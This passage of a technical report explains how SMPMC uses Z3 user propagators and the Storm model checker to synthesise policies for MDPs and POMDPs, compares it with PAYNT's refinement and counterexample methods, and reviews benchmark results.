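| Final | No decisions are left | Checks the complete assignment |
| Fresh | Z3 opens a new solver for a side question, as it does for "for all" | Keeps track of the new context, so that it can report conflicts there |
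| Created | A new instance of *viable* appears, for example with an environment filled in | Keeps track of the new instance |

Z3 stores each parameter as a row of bits, and the beetle's four directions need two bits. Z3 calls Fixed only when every bit of a parameter has a value, so SMPMC makes no check while only one of a direction's two bits is set.

The interface also has Push and Pop callbacks, which notify a propagator when Z3 makes or withdraws a guess, and a Decide callback, which lets a propagator replace Z3's choice of the next variable. Heck and colleagues do not use information from the model checker to guide the search this way, but they suggest it as a possible improvement.

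A user propagator also makes some of the solver's usual simplifications unsafe. For example, if a variable never appears negated in a formula, a solver can normally set it to true at once. That assignment can be wrong if a callback later adds a clause containing the negated variable.

### One check, step by step

Let *K* be the partial assignment that Z3 has built so far. It assigns values to some parameters and sets *viable* to true. The theory solver then does the following.

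1. **Collect.** Let η be the set of all permitted assignments that agree with the values in *K*.
2. **Build the induced MDP.** In each state, keep the actions whose label contains at least one assignment from η, and delete the others.
3. **Compute.** Use Storm to find the maximal value of this MDP, which is the best value that any policy can achieve with the remaining actions.
4. **Compare.** If the maximal value is below ν, report *K* as a conflict. Otherwise do nothing, and Z3 continues its search.

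If *K* contains the statement that *viable* is false, the theory solver computes the minimal value instead and reports a conflict if that value is at least ν. This case occurs when Z3 searches for an environment in which a policy fails. If *K* contains several instances of *viable*, the theory solver checks each one.

*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithms that Storm offers for step 3. One of them, value iteration, starts with the number 0 for every state and repeatedly replaces each number with the best result that any action gives, based on the previous numbers. For the robot from the first section, with the exit worth 1 and a free choice of action in the corridor and the closet, the number for the corridor is 0.8 after one round, 0.96 after three and 0.992 after five, and it approaches 1. Such methods stop at an approximation,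 whereas the proofs below assume exact values.

Now suppose the beetle starts in the south-west corner and has to reach the target with probability 1. Z3 has fixed the direction as north on yellow, south on red and west on blue. It has not yet fixed the direction on green, so η contains four assignments. In the induced MDP, the beetle has a choice only on the green tile.

The starting tile is yellow, so the beetle goes north. This takes it to a blue tile at the western edge of the grid, where it walks into the wall forever. It never reaches the green tile, so the maximal value is 0. Since 0 is below the threshold of 1, the theory solver reports a conflict, and Z3 does not have to try the four directions for green.

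A check with only the action for yellow fixed would have found no conflict. Some policies that go north on yellow reach the target with probability 1, so the maximal value at that point is 1.

### Why the conflicts are correct

Suppose the maximal value of the induced MDP is below ν, and take any assignment θ in η. In each state, θ selects exactly one action. The label of that action contains θ, so step 2 kept it. The choices of θ are therefore one of the policies available in the induced MDP, and its value cannot exceed the maximum. With *V*(θ) for the value of the chain that θ selects, this gives:

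*V*(θ) ≤ maximal value of the induced MDP < ν

The theory therefore contains the fact that θ is not viable, which contradicts *K*. Any assignment outside η either violates τ or disagrees with a value in *K*. So no assignment can satisfy *K*, which makes *K* a conflict. The proof for the negated predicate is the same, except that it uses the minimum. If the minimal value is at least ν, every assignment in η is viable.

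The inequality comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who use it in their synthesis tool PAYNT. They call a policy consistent if it never uses two values of the same parameter. Every complete assignment corresponds to a consistent policy, and the best policy overall is at least as good as the best consistent one.

The converse does not hold, because the induced MDP lets each state choose its action separately. For example, the robot with the ambiguous camera has no memoryless policy that meets a threshold of 0.9. But before Z3 fixes the robot's single parameter, the induced MDP allows "forward" in the corridor and "back" in the closet, so its maximal value is 1 and the theory solver finds no conflict. Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" only after it has tried both actions and found a conflict for each.

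For a complete assignment, the induced MDP is a Markov chain, so its maximal and minimal values are equal and the check is exact. Z3 calls Final before it accepts any assignment, so it can't accept a policy that fails the check. There are finitely many assignments, and each failed check excludes at least one of them, so the search ends as long as Z3 does not keep discarding and rederiving the same conflicts forever.

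Completeness therefore depends on checking complete assignments. Checking partial assignments only saves time, and in the worst case it finds no conflicts and Z3 has to go through the complete assignments one by one. A fast and exact check for partial assignments is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether a partial assignment is a conflict is NP-hard, as Heck and colleagues note.

### Making conflicts smaller

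The conflict in the beetle example consists of three directions and excludes four policies, one for each direction on green. But the direction on red does not contribute to the failure, because the beetle only visits one yellow and one blue tile. If the theory solver leaves red out, the conflict consists of north on yellow and west on blue, which excludes 16 of the 192 permitted policies.

Heck and colleagues define which parameters can be left out of a conflict. An action's label depends on a parameter if changing that parameter alone can move a permitted assignment into or out of the label. The theory solver finds all states reachable from the start in the induced MDP and keeps a parameter in the conflict only if some label in those states depends on it. In the implementation, each label is a partial assignment, such as *blue* = 3, so the theory solver only has to go through the reachable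 states and note which parameters occur in their labels.

This works for red because red appears in no label on the beetle's two tiles. The beetle has the same actions on these tiles and reaches the same places whatever red's value is, so the maximal value is still 0. The smaller conflict is not always the smallest possible, because a parameter that occurs in a reachable state stays in the conflict even if changing its value would not help.

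The joint constraint can make a conflict too broad. Suppose the beetle could reach only blue tiles and Z3 had fixed yellow to north. Since blue and yellow must differ, no assignment in η goes north on blue, and step 2 deletes that action. If the maximal value of the remaining MDP were below the threshold, the theory solver would report a conflict and drop yellow because it occurs in no reachable label. The conflict would then contain only the predicate, so it would exclude every policy, including those that go north on blue, which the check did not cover.

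The paper's formal definitions do not rule this case out, because they count only permitted assignments. The problem disappears if the induced MDP keeps every action whose own label agrees with the values in *K* and leaves the joint constraint to Z3. Extra actions can only raise the maximal value, so the correctness proof still holds.

### One policy for all environments

So far the environment has been fixed. If the beetle may start in any of three corners, the formula contains a "for all", which Z3 handles with *model-based quantifier instantiation*. Ge and de Moura (2009) introduced this method in *Complete Instantiation for Quantified Formulas in Satisfiabiliby Modulo Theories*. Solvers at the time mostly used E-matching, which chooses values for the quantified variables by looking for syntactic patterns in the formula, but usually needs hints from the user and can miss proofs. In the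 2008 competition for SMT solvers, Z3 was the only solver that correctly identified satisfiable problems with quantifiers.

For policy synthesis, the method alternates between two searches.

1. **Propose.** Find a policy that meets all requirements collected so far. If there is none, return "unsatisfiable".
2. **Attack.** Insert this policy into the formula and search for a permitted environment in which it is not viable. If there is none, return the policy.
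3. **Learn.** Add a requirement based on the environment found, and go back to step 1.

In Heck and colleagues' example, Z3 first generates the failing policy from the previous section: west on red, east on green and blue, and north on yellow. It then opens a new solver for the attack, which triggers the Fresh callback, and finds the south-east corner (column 2, row 0). The tile there is green, so the beetle walks east into the wall.

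Z3 must now rule out this policy. In Ge and de Moura's procedure, the new requirement, *viable*(*red*, *green*, *blue*, *yellow*, 2, 0), contains the environment's values but leaves the policy open. This is a new instance of the predicate, so Z3 calls Created. Heck and colleagues describe the result as a conflict that excludes at least the proposed policy and possibly others.

For the beetle, it can exclude many more. As soon as Z3 tries east on green again, the theory solver checks the new instance. The beetle gets stuck in the south-east corner whatever the other directions are, so the maximal value is 0. Only the direction on green matters in the reachable states, so the resulting conflict excludes all 48 permitted policies that go east on green.

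Z3 next proposes east on red and blue, and north on green and yellow. The search for a start that breaks this policy uses the negated predicate and therefore minimal values. Suppose the solver first tries column 0, which leaves the south-west and north-west corners. The only choice in the induced MDP is then between these two starts. The policy reaches the target with probability 1 from both, so the minimal value is 1. The theory solver reports a conflict, which rules out both corners as breaking starts with a single calculation. Column 2 leaves only the south-east corner, where the value is also 1. The search returns "unsatisfiable", so the policy is robust.

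If each requirement leaves the policy open in this way, a start that has broken one proposal can't break a later one. In the beetle example, at most three proposals can therefore fail, and in general at most one can fail for each environment, although finding a single proposal or attack can take a long search. Proving that no robust policy exists may take only a few environments, because the search ends as soon as no policy works in all the environments collected so far.

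### Guess-and-check and convex optimisation

PAYNT also combines a SAT solver with Storm. In one of its modes, known as guess-and-check or counterexample-guided synthesis, the SAT solver chooses a complete policy and Storm evaluates the resulting Markov chain. If the policy fails, PAYNT searches for a counterexample, a part of the chain that violates the requirement on its own. All policies that share the parameters used in this part also fail.

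Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a power manager for a device that stores incoming requests in a queue. A candidate whose queue holds only one request loses too many requests. The counterexample shows that the queue is too small whatever the power settings are, so PAYNT can discard every candidate with this queue size after checking one.

Guess-and-check evaluates one complete policy and then has to work out which other policies fail for the same reason. Heck and colleagues point out that this second step often takes a lot of computation and that the underlying problem is NP-hard, but without it the method would have to try every policy. SMPMC instead evaluates a partial assignment, so its result applies to a whole set of policies from the start, and shrinking the conflict takes only a search through the reachable states. Guess-and-check also has no simple way to handle "for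 all", because the model checker would have to evaluate each policy in every environment.

However, checking one complete policy can take much less computation than checking an MDP that represents many policies. The MDP may have far more reachable states than the Markov chain of any single policy, and its values can be harder to compute. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the counterexample method for this reason.

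Other researchers had already connected SAT solvers to numerical methods. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) describes a solver for systems in which an attacker may have manipulated some of the sensors. It follows the usual lazy approach. Its theory solver handles convex constraints on real numbers and returns a certificate explaining each contradiction.

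SMPMC divides the work in the same way, but its formula contains no numerical constraints. In the sensor problem, the formula includes these constraints, and the theory solver checks whether they can all hold at once. In SMPMC, the partial assignment selects a part of the colored MDP, and the theory solver computes the value of that part.

### Where the time goes

Each time Z3 assigns a value, Storm may have to solve another MDP, and SMPMC spends most of its time on model checking. Heck and colleagues therefore cache the result of every check. The same partial assignment can come up more than once because Z3 treats reported conflicts as learned clauses and may delete them later. Bjørner and colleagues observed this in their queens example, where the propagator had to store old solutions and exclude them again. SMPMC also uses incremental data structures to save work when it solves a series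 of similar MDPs.

SMPMC makes no checks until Z3 reaches its first complete assignment. If that assignment gives a good policy, SMPMC needs to evaluate only one Markov chain.

The number of checks and the time each one takes vary widely. A power-management model with about 1.65 million states took 53 seconds and a single iteration to prove unsatisfiable. A maze-like grid with three memory nodes and 54 states took nearly 12 minutes and 575,661 iterations.

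## Abstractions that prune sets of policies

SMPMC saves time only when a check on a partial assignment excludes many policies at once. How many it can exclude depends on how far the best value of the induced MDP exceeds the values that permitted policies reach. PAYNT uses the same kind of model in a different search, so it has the same limit.

### How loose the bound can be

The induced MDP is an over-approximation because it allows different actions in states that should share one. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the resulting upper bound to the Q-MDP bound, an older upper bound on the value of a POMDP policy that assumes the agent will see the full state.

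*Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2021) explains where the looseness comes from. An exact model, the all-in-one MDP, contains a separate copy of the system for each assignment. The first move selects a copy, and the run stays in it. The best value of this model is the value of the best permitted policy, but the model grows in proportion to the number of assignments. Merging all copies of the same state makes the model small. However, a merged state no longer records which copy the run is in, so a policy can follow one assignment in one state and another in the next.

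A small model constructed for this report shows how large this drawback can be. States *s*₀ and *s*₁ have the same colour, so a policy must take the same action in both. The run starts in *s*₀.

| | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|
| In *s*₀ | go to *s*₁ | go to the sink |
| In *s*₁ | go to the sink | go to the goal |

The sink is a state the agent can never leave. A policy that always takes *a* reaches it through *s*₁, and a policy that always takes *b* reaches it directly from *s*₀, so both have value 0. The induced MDP also allows *a* in *s*₀ followed by *b* in *s*₁, which reaches the goal with probability 1. The bound is therefore 1 while the true maximum is 0, the largest possible gap between two probabilities.

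We can place *k* such gadgets side by side, each with its own colour, so that the run enters each one with probability 1/*k*. The policy has to reach the goal with probability at least 0.5, but all 2ᵏ policies have value 0. If a solver has fixed the actions for *j* colours, only the other *k* − *j* gadgets contribute to the bound. Each contributes 1/*k*, so the bound is (*k* − *j*)/*k*.

For *k* = 20, fixing 10 colours gives a bound of exactly 0.5, which is not below the threshold. Fixing 11 gives 0.45. Every conflict therefore fixes the actions for at least 11 colours and excludes at most 2⁹ = 512 of the 2²⁰ policies. To exclude them all, the theory solver must report at least 2²⁰/2⁹ = 2,048 conflicts. Z3 can combine these into shorter clauses, but those clauses follow from the reported conflicts and exclude no further policies. A solver can reach the minimum of 2,048 by going through all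 the ways to fix the same 11 colours.

This is much better than checking 1,048,576 policies one by one, but the number still grows exponentially. With 40 gadgets it is 2²¹, about 2.1 million, for a model with only 83 states. The problem itself is easy because the gadgets are independent. Evaluating the two policies of each gadget separately takes 40 small calculations for *k* = 20.

The threshold also affects how many policies each conflict excludes. At a threshold of 0.9, fixing three of the 20 colours is enough for a conflict, and eight conflicts finish the search. At 0.05, the solver has to fix all 20 colours, so each conflict excludes a single policy. The closer the threshold is to the value that policies can achieve, the tighter the bound must be to be useful.

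### Splitting a set where its choices disagree

PAYNT's *abstraction refinement* starts with the set of all policies and computes the best value of the induced MDP. If the value is below the threshold, PAYNT discards the set. Otherwise it checks whether the policy that achieves this value is consistent, meaning that it never uses two values of the same parameter. If so, the policy is a solution. If not, PAYNT picks a parameter for which the policy uses two values and splits the set in two, so that each part permits only one of them. Neither part contains the inconsistent policy, and PAYNT repeats the procedure on both.

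For the robot with the ambiguous camera and a threshold of 0.9, PAYNT first computes a bound of 1, which comes from going forward in the corridor and back in the closet. These two states share a parameter, so PAYNT splits on it. The best value is 0.8 in the "forward" part and 0 in the "back" part. Both are below 0.9, so three calculations prove that no memoryless deterministic policy meets the threshold.

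When the best policy is inconsistent in several parameters, the choice of which one to split on largely determines how long the search takes. Andriushchenko and colleagues score each of these parameters. In each state, they use the values already computed for the next states to find the difference between the best and worst actions that the parameter's conflicting values select. They multiply this difference by the expected number of visits to the state and sum the products over all states. PAYNT splits on the parameter with the highest score. With this and other improvements, one maze problem that had taken an earlier version 3,028 seconds took less than one second.

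The score does not help with the 20 equal gadgets. PAYNT can discard a set only after fixing 11 colours, so it must discard at least 2,048 sets. A binary tree with 2,048 leaves has 2,047 inner nodes, so at one model-checking call per node, PAYNT makes at least 4,095 calls.

The induced MDP can itself also require a lot of computation. In DecTiger, a standard problem in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, the observations are random, so PAYNT has to build them into the states. Nearly every action can then lead to every state. Each additional memory node makes the model larger, and good controllers for this problem need many nodes.

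### Generalising from one failing policy

The opposite approach is guess-and-check, in which a synthesiser proposes complete policies and a verifier traces each failure to a part of the resulting Markov chain. *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (2019) applied it to sets of Markov chains.

An example from Češka and colleagues has two open parameters. From state 0, a run moves to state 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to state 2 or 3, depending on parameter *k*₂. Parameter *k*₃ determines where the run goes from states 2 and 3. The probability of reaching state 2 must be at most 0.4.

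Suppose the first candidate sets both parameters to 2. It fails, and state 0 alone is enough to prove it, because the first step already reaches state 2 with probability 0.5. The behaviour of state 0 depends on *k*₂ but not on *k*₃. Every candidate with *k*₂ = 2 therefore fails, so the synthesiser can discard the other one without building its chain.

A counterexample is a set of states *C* for which the chain fails the requirement even under a favourable assumption about every run that leaves *C*. If the requirement is an upper limit on a probability, the verifier assumes that these runs never reach the target. If it is a lower limit, the verifier assumes that they do. The failure therefore does not depend on anything outside *C*, so the conflict contains only the parameters that affect the states in *C*. Smaller conflicts can exclude larger sets of candidates, as *Inductive Synthesis for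 Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (2021) notes.

A counterexample excludes more policies when it involves fewer parameters, regardless of how many states it has. One with a thousand states and one parameter excludes more than one with three states and three parameters. Finding a smallest counterexample is NP-complete, so PAYNT uses a greedy method. It starts with no parameters and keeps only the states whose actions depend on no parameters. If these states do not yet form a counterexample, it picks a reachable state outside the set, adds that state's parameters, and repeats the check.

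This method also fails on the gadgets. To get a lower limit, the verifier must assume that any gadget outside *C* leads to the goal. The counterexample for a failing policy must therefore contain at least 11 gadgets. The count of 2,048 applies again, even with a perfect algorithm for finding small counterexamples.

PAYNT can replace the extreme assumptions with bounds from abstraction refinement. If the induced MDP shows that every policy in the current set reaches the target from some state with probability at least 0.3, the verifier can use 0.3 for that state instead of 0. The counterexample may then need fewer states. (For a requirement of the form "less than λ", these have to be lower bounds. The definition that Andriushchenko and colleagues print uses upper bounds, with which an empty counterexample could exclude policies that meet the requirement.)

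PAYNT's hybrid mode alternates between refinement and the counterexample method, and gives more time to whichever is discarding more policies per second. It can be much faster than either method alone. On a navigation problem with about 10⁴¹ controllers, refinement alone needed about 76,000 iterations, and the counterexample method alone timed out after 30 minutes. The hybrid finished in under a second, with 61 refinement steps and two counterexample steps.

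### What carries over from a failure

SMPMC evaluates sets of policies, as refinement does, but stores its results as clauses, as the counterexample method does. A variant of the gadget model shows the effect. The run enters one heavy gadget with probability 0.6 and each of ten light gadgets with probability 0.04, and the threshold is again 0.5. Fixing the heavy gadget's colour lowers the bound to 0.4, so this colour alone determines whether the threshold can be met.

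In each gadget, the two actions differ by 1 in both states, and the best policy of the induced MDP visits both states. The heavy colour scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and each light colour scores 0.08. PAYNT's refinement therefore splits on the heavy colour first and finishes after three calculations.

SMPMC needs only two conflicts if Z3 fixes the heavy colour first, but Z3 chooses its variables without information from the model checker. If Z3 always fixed this colour last, every conflict would contain all 11 colours, because SMPMC removes only parameters that affect no reachable state. SMPMC would then need 2,048 conflicts. The counterexample method can finish after two failing policies if it finds the smallest counterexamples, but its greedy search may add light gadgets before it reaches the heavy one.

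Refinement therefore makes better use of the model checker's numbers. It also checks whether the best policy of the induced MDP is consistent and, if so, can return it at once. In an ordinary MDP, where the agent sees the full state and can choose freely, the first calculation is always enough. SMPMC, by contrast, only compares the value with the threshold and continues its search if there is no conflict.

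Clause learning has an advantage over refinement when the same failure can occur in many parts of the search. In the beetle example, going north on yellow and west on blue fails whatever the beetle does on red and green. SMPMC records this failure in one clause, which rules out every policy that makes those two choices. Refinement discards only the set it is checking, so if it has already split on the direction for red, it may have to find the same failure separately in each part.

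Clauses also make it easier to handle rules that connect several parameters. Češka and colleagues report that refinement has difficulty with such rules, whereas the counterexample method can add them to its SMT solver's formula. Refinement describes a set by listing the allowed values for each parameter, and such lists cannot express the rule that blue and yellow must differ. SMPMC passes the rules to Z3, so it should probably do well on problems with many of them, such as the search for a small decision tree.

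The counterexample method should be faster than refinement when each policy visits only a small part of a large model, because its Markov chains are then much smaller than the induced MDP. In one grid problem with four memory nodes, it took 22 seconds and refinement took 64. It timed out on most of the other problems that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. At first it excluded much of the search space with small conflicts, but it found only large ones in what remained. Češka and colleagues found that the method does better the further a problem is from having a solution, and much worse when the threshold is close to the true probability.

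### A game against the environment

With several possible environments, the induced MDP is loose in a second way, because if the environment has not yet been fixed, the maximising policy chooses it along with the actions. A low value then proves that every policy fails in every environment, but a high value may come from one favourable environment or from switching between several.

*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2024) separates the two choices by turning the model into a game. In each state, Player 1 chooses an action, and Player 2 chooses the environment in which it takes effect. Player 1 tries to reach the target and Player 2 tries to prevent it. In the paper's example with two environments, the ordinary abstraction gives a maximum of 0.8, which doesn't show whether a single policy can meet a threshold of 0.5 in both. The game has a value of 0.6, so Player 1's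 strategy reaches the target with probability at least 0.6 in both environments.

This conclusion is safe because Player 2 could always choose the same environment. A strategy that succeeds against everything Player 2 can do therefore also succeeds in each fixed environment, so it is a robust policy. If Player 2 moved first, Player 1 could choose a different action for each environment, and winning the game would no longer produce a single robust policy. The game would also need up to one extra state per environment for each original state, instead of one per action.

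If Player 1 loses the game, the result is usually inconclusive, because Player 2 may change the environment during the run. Suppose a robot has to deliver coffee to a desk that is in one of two cells. A robot that visits both cells always succeeds, but in the game Player 2 can keep moving the desk to the cell where the robot is not. A loss is conclusive only if Player 2's best strategy stays with one environment, in which case no policy reaches the threshold in that environment.

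Andriushchenko and colleagues use the game to find a suitable policy for each environment, with as few different policies as possible. Their algorithm first looks for one policy that suits the whole set. If the game does not provide one, the algorithm uses the ordinary abstraction to test whether every environment lacks a suitable policy. If this is also inconclusive, it splits the set and repeats both tests on each part. The result is a tree in which each leaf contains either a policy or a proof that none exists. Afterwards, the algorithm merges policies that agree in all states that both can reach. In one model of a planetary rover, this reduced about 38,000 policies to 69.

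The method works well when similar environments allow the same policy. In a task with moving obstacles, it found 246 policies that together cover 94 million environments in under half an hour. Solving the environments one at a time covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours. The best way to split the environments depends on how many of them have a solution. Separating those that have one from those that do not was about 15 times faster on a model in which 47% had a solution, but it timed out on three models in which all or nearly all of them did.

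The team also tried replacing Player 2 with a random choice of environment at each step. This made the model faster to solve, but its policies worked in far fewer environments, so the algorithm had to split more often. It could no longer solve the largest models within the time limit.

Among the benchmarks, the game performs worst on Rocks-6-4, where a robot on a six-by-six grid has to visit four cells whose positions vary across about 7,000 environments. A policy that visits every cell of the grid works in all of these environments, but the game cannot find it for any set of two or more environments, because Player 2 keeps moving the four cells away from the robot. The algorithm made almost two model-checking calls per environment, took about five times as long as solving each environment separately, and ended with 2,238 policies.

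Heck and colleagues used SMPMC to find a single policy for the same problem in 249 seconds. The policy is a decision tree with five nodes, and they proved that no smaller tree works. The robot slips to the left of its direction with probability 10%, and under this policy the slips make it move in a spiral that eventually covers the whole grid. SMPMC avoids the game's difficulty because each requirement that Z3 adds refers to one fixed environment. The comparison is not entirely even, because restricting the search to small trees also leaves far fewer policies to consider.

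Refinement can also be made robust without a game. Heck and colleagues extended PAYNT with an inner loop that goes through the environments one at a time. The loop computes the best policy for the first environment and releases the decisions that this policy never uses there. In the next environment, it keeps the remaining decisions and fills in the open ones as needed. If the policy fails in some environment, the loop compares it with the best policy for that environment and uses the differences to decide where to split. Replacing the inner loop with a second abstraction worked less well because it required fixing the whole policy based on only one environment.

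### Refinement for conditional probabilities

Some requirements concern only the runs in which a certain event occurs. An aircraft monitor, for example, may need the probability of danger given its sensor readings so far. If *G* is the danger and *E* the evidence, this probability is Pr(*G* and *E*)/Pr(*E*). Maximising the numerator and denominator separately cannot identify the best policy for such a fraction. Suppose one policy gives 0.3/0.6 and another gives 0.1/0.1. The separate maxima are 0.3 and 0.6, with a ratio of 0.5, but the second policy achieves 1.

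*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* removes the fraction. Some policy reaches a threshold λ exactly when the maximum of

Pr(*G* and *E*) − λ · Pr(*E*)

is at least 0, counting only policies under which *E* can occur. At λ = 0.9, the two policies above give −0.24 and 0.01, so the answer is yes. A model checker can compute this maximum as an ordinary expected reward. The previous method sent every run that could no longer produce the evidence back to the start, which added loops that make the values slow to compute.

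With this test, refinement works much as before. In the paper's example, two states share a colour and the threshold is 0.6. The first bound is 2/3, but it comes from a policy that takes different actions in the two states. After the split, one part never produces the evidence, and the other has a maximum of 5/9, about 0.56. Three checks are therefore enough to rule out all four consistent policies.

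Unlike with ordinary probabilities, the best policy may need to remember whether it has already seen *G* or *E*. The memoryless policies in the family cannot do this, so the bound can be loose even without shared colours. The calculation also gives a value only for the starting state, so PAYNT cannot compute its usual score for choosing a split. It instead uses a simpler rule, splitting at the inconsistent state farthest from the start.

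Even so, it solved an airport monitoring problem with about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ consistent policies in only 21 seconds. It ran for 15 minutes, at about 1,200 refinement steps per second, without solving a model of a ladder-shaped network with about 8.6 × 10¹¹ policies and only 251 states. It solved a variant of that network with twice as many states and ten times as many policies in about five minutes.

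## How far policy synthesis scales in experiments

The gadgets in the previous section show how large a search can become, but not how often this happens on models researchers use. The main evidence comes from Heck and colleagues, who ran SMPMC, PAYNT and a monolithic encoding on 372 benchmarks. Each run had one processor core, 16 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes. About half of the benchmarks have a solution, and for the others the tools had to prove that none exists.

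### Solved benchmarks in four classes

The benchmarks fall into four classes:

- Robust trees: find a decision tree with a given number of nodes that works in every environment. This class consists of 14 models, each with eight tree sizes from 1 to 15 nodes.
- Constrained synthesis: find a small tree for a single POMDP, or a Markov chain from a given set that stays within a cost limit.
- Robust synthesis: find one policy, of any shape, that works in every environment.
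- Plain synthesis: find a controller with a fixed amount of memory for one POMDP, or a suitable Markov chain from a set, with no further rules.

| Class | Benchmarks | SMPMC | PAYNT, refinement | PAYNT, counterexamples | Monolithic encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trees | 112 | 77 | – | – | 24 |
| Constrained synthesis | 72 | 54 | – | 54 | 31 |
| Robust synthesis | 82 | 43 | 43 | – | 7 |
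| Plain synthesis | 106 | 88 | 86 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 372 | 262 | 129 | 78 | 92 |

A dash means the tool does not support the class. Refinement cannot handle joint constraints, and the counterexample method cannot handle "for all". The counterexample method also does not support 57 of the plain benchmarks, and it solved 24 of the remaining 49. PAYNT's hybrid mode has the same restriction and solved 23.

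The totals of 262 and 129 are therefore not directly comparable. On the 188 benchmarks that both tools support, SMPMC solved 131 and PAYNT's refinement solved 129. SMPMC's main advantage is that it covers all four classes. For robust trees, its only competitor was the monolithic encoding. SMPMC solved every benchmark that the encoding solved, about 20 times faster on average, and 53 more.

In constrained synthesis, SMPMC and the counterexample method each solved one benchmark that the other did not. SMPMC proved in 1.5 seconds that no solution to a maze problem stays within the cost limit. The counterexample method took about two minutes to rule out three-node trees for a large drone model.

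In robust synthesis, SMPMC and PAYNT solved the same number of benchmarks, but each solved 16 that the other did not. Those that only PAYNT solved mostly have far more assignments. Of these, 14 have at least 10²⁷⁵, while 13 of the 16 that only SMPMC solved have fewer than 10²⁰⁰. These counts use the version of PAYNT that goes through the environments one at a time. Another version, which replaces this loop with a second abstraction, solved five of the 16 benchmarks counted above as solved only by SMPMC.

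Heck and colleagues chose the benchmarks, mostly from earlier papers on PAYNT and related methods. They also wrote the monolithic baseline and the robust extension of PAYNT. Some of them develop PAYNT, and its refinement mode was already tuned to the plain benchmarks, so they probably did not put it at a disadvantage on those. The totals also depend on how many variants of each model they included. For example, one easy model adds eight solved benchmarks to the total for robust trees, one for each size.

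Other groups have yet to test SMPMC in this way. Zvizdenco and colleagues cite it but call their own sensor problem "fundamentally different" and use other methods. The Storm tutorial by Volk and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SMPMC, uses PAYNT to search for small trees. SMPMC's code and benchmarks are public, so anyone can repeat the experiments.

All 372 models are finite and have known transition probabilities. None involves a trained neural network, so the scores provide no evidence of how well solvers can verify one.

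### States, assignments and checks

We can group the plain and robust benchmarks by size to test whether larger models are harder. Heck and colleagues report sizes for 182 of the 188.

| | Benchmarks | Solved by SMPMC | Solved by PAYNT, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 states | 24 | 17 (71%) | 14 (58%) |
| Fewer than 10,000 states | 158 | 114 (72%) | 114 (72%) |
| More than 10¹⁰⁰ assignments | 36 | 9 (25%) | 26 (72%) |
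| Fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ assignments | 146 | 122 (84%) | 102 (70%) |

SMPMC's success rate depends heavily on the number of assignments but not on the number of states. PAYNT shows the opposite pattern, though more weakly. Many of these benchmarks are variants of the same few models, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

The number of states is a poor predictor of running time. SMPMC's running time is roughly the number of theory-solver checks multiplied by the time per check, and a larger model mainly increases the time per check. The satisfiable version of the power-management model, with 1.65 million states, needed only two checks and took 46 seconds. The grid with 54 states took longer overall because it needed 575,661 checks, though each took only about a thousandth of a second.

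The number of assignments does not reliably show how hard a single model is to solve either. SMPMC found a robust policy for a planetary rover model with about 10⁶⁰⁸ assignments in 5 seconds, using 19 checks. It timed out on a rock-collecting POMDP with about 10¹⁰⁷⁶ assignments, but PAYNT solved the satisfiable version of that problem in 1.3 seconds.

The number of policies each check excludes matters more directly. On the unsatisfiable version of the rover problem, SMPMC excluded all of the roughly 10⁶⁰⁸ assignments with three checks. By contrast, one small POMDP with 108 states has only 81 memoryless policies, but proving that none of them meets the threshold took 114 checks, more than checking each policy separately would have taken.

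The same model can be easy or hard to solve depending on the requirement. One power-management model with several environments has 1,594 states and about 10²⁷⁷ assignments. SMPMC took 879 seconds and 40,197 checks on the satisfiable version, but 0.7 seconds and four checks on the unsatisfiable version. Both versions are the same size, so the difference presumably comes from the threshold.

These results fit the explanation that coupled parameters make synthesis hard by loosening the bounds, as they do in the gadgets. This is an inference, because Heck and colleagues did not report how far the bounds were from the best permitted values.

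PAYNT uses the same bounds and did much better on the benchmarks with more than 10¹⁰⁰ assignments, so loose bounds can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason for the difference is that PAYNT makes more use of the model checker's results, both to recognise a solution early and to decide where to split. PAYNT's robust extension also stops as soon as it finds an environment in which even the best policy misses the threshold. This may be why it took two seconds to prove a drone problem with about 10¹⁵⁵² assignments unsatisfiable, while SMPMC timed out.

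The monolithic encoding was occasionally the fastest method. For one POMDP with two memory nodes and about 10¹⁷ controllers, it proved in 108 seconds that there is no solution. SMPMC took 406 seconds, and PAYNT's refinement timed out.

### The cost of memory

The clearest series of results comes from the unsatisfiable versions of the 54-state grid, which Heck and colleagues tested with different amounts of memory.

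| Memory nodes | States | Controllers | SMPMC: checks | SMPMC: seconds | PAYNT, refinement: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1.6 × 10⁴ | 1,459 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 38 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 18,026 | 16 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 54 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 575,661 | 709 | 19 |
| 4 | 70 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | time-out | time-out | 623 |

Each extra node adds only 16 states but multiplies the number of controllers by more than 100,000. The number of checks grows far less, by a factor of 12 and then 32, because the checks exclude most of the added controllers. Even so, both tools reach their limit at around four nodes.

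Chakraborty and colleagues found the same limit when they tested PAYNT independently with a ten-minute timeout. Some of their problems were grids of up to 20 by 20 cells with randomly placed holes, where a robot can't tell the safe cells apart. A controller with one node is usually enough to stay out of the holes with the required probability. PAYNT found one in 39 of 40 cases, typically within about a hundredth of a second.

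PAYNT did much worse when the controller needed more memory. It found a five-node controller for a hallway with 16 states in 1.4 seconds, but none for a similar hallway with 24 states. It also found none for a 154-state hallway where the robot has to go right 50 times and then down, without being able to tell the cells apart. The plan is simple, but a deterministic controller needs enough memory to count the steps.

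The learning method by Chakraborty and colleagues found a 53-node controller for this hallway in 139 seconds, and Storm confirmed that it works. The method does not fix the controller's size beforehand, so large controllers are less of a problem. However, it cannot prove that no controller exists, and it works less well when there are many observations. Storm's POMDP method found a randomised policy for the same hallway in about a second, so the hallway is hard for PAYNT because of the kind of controller PAYNT searches for.

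### Time and tree size

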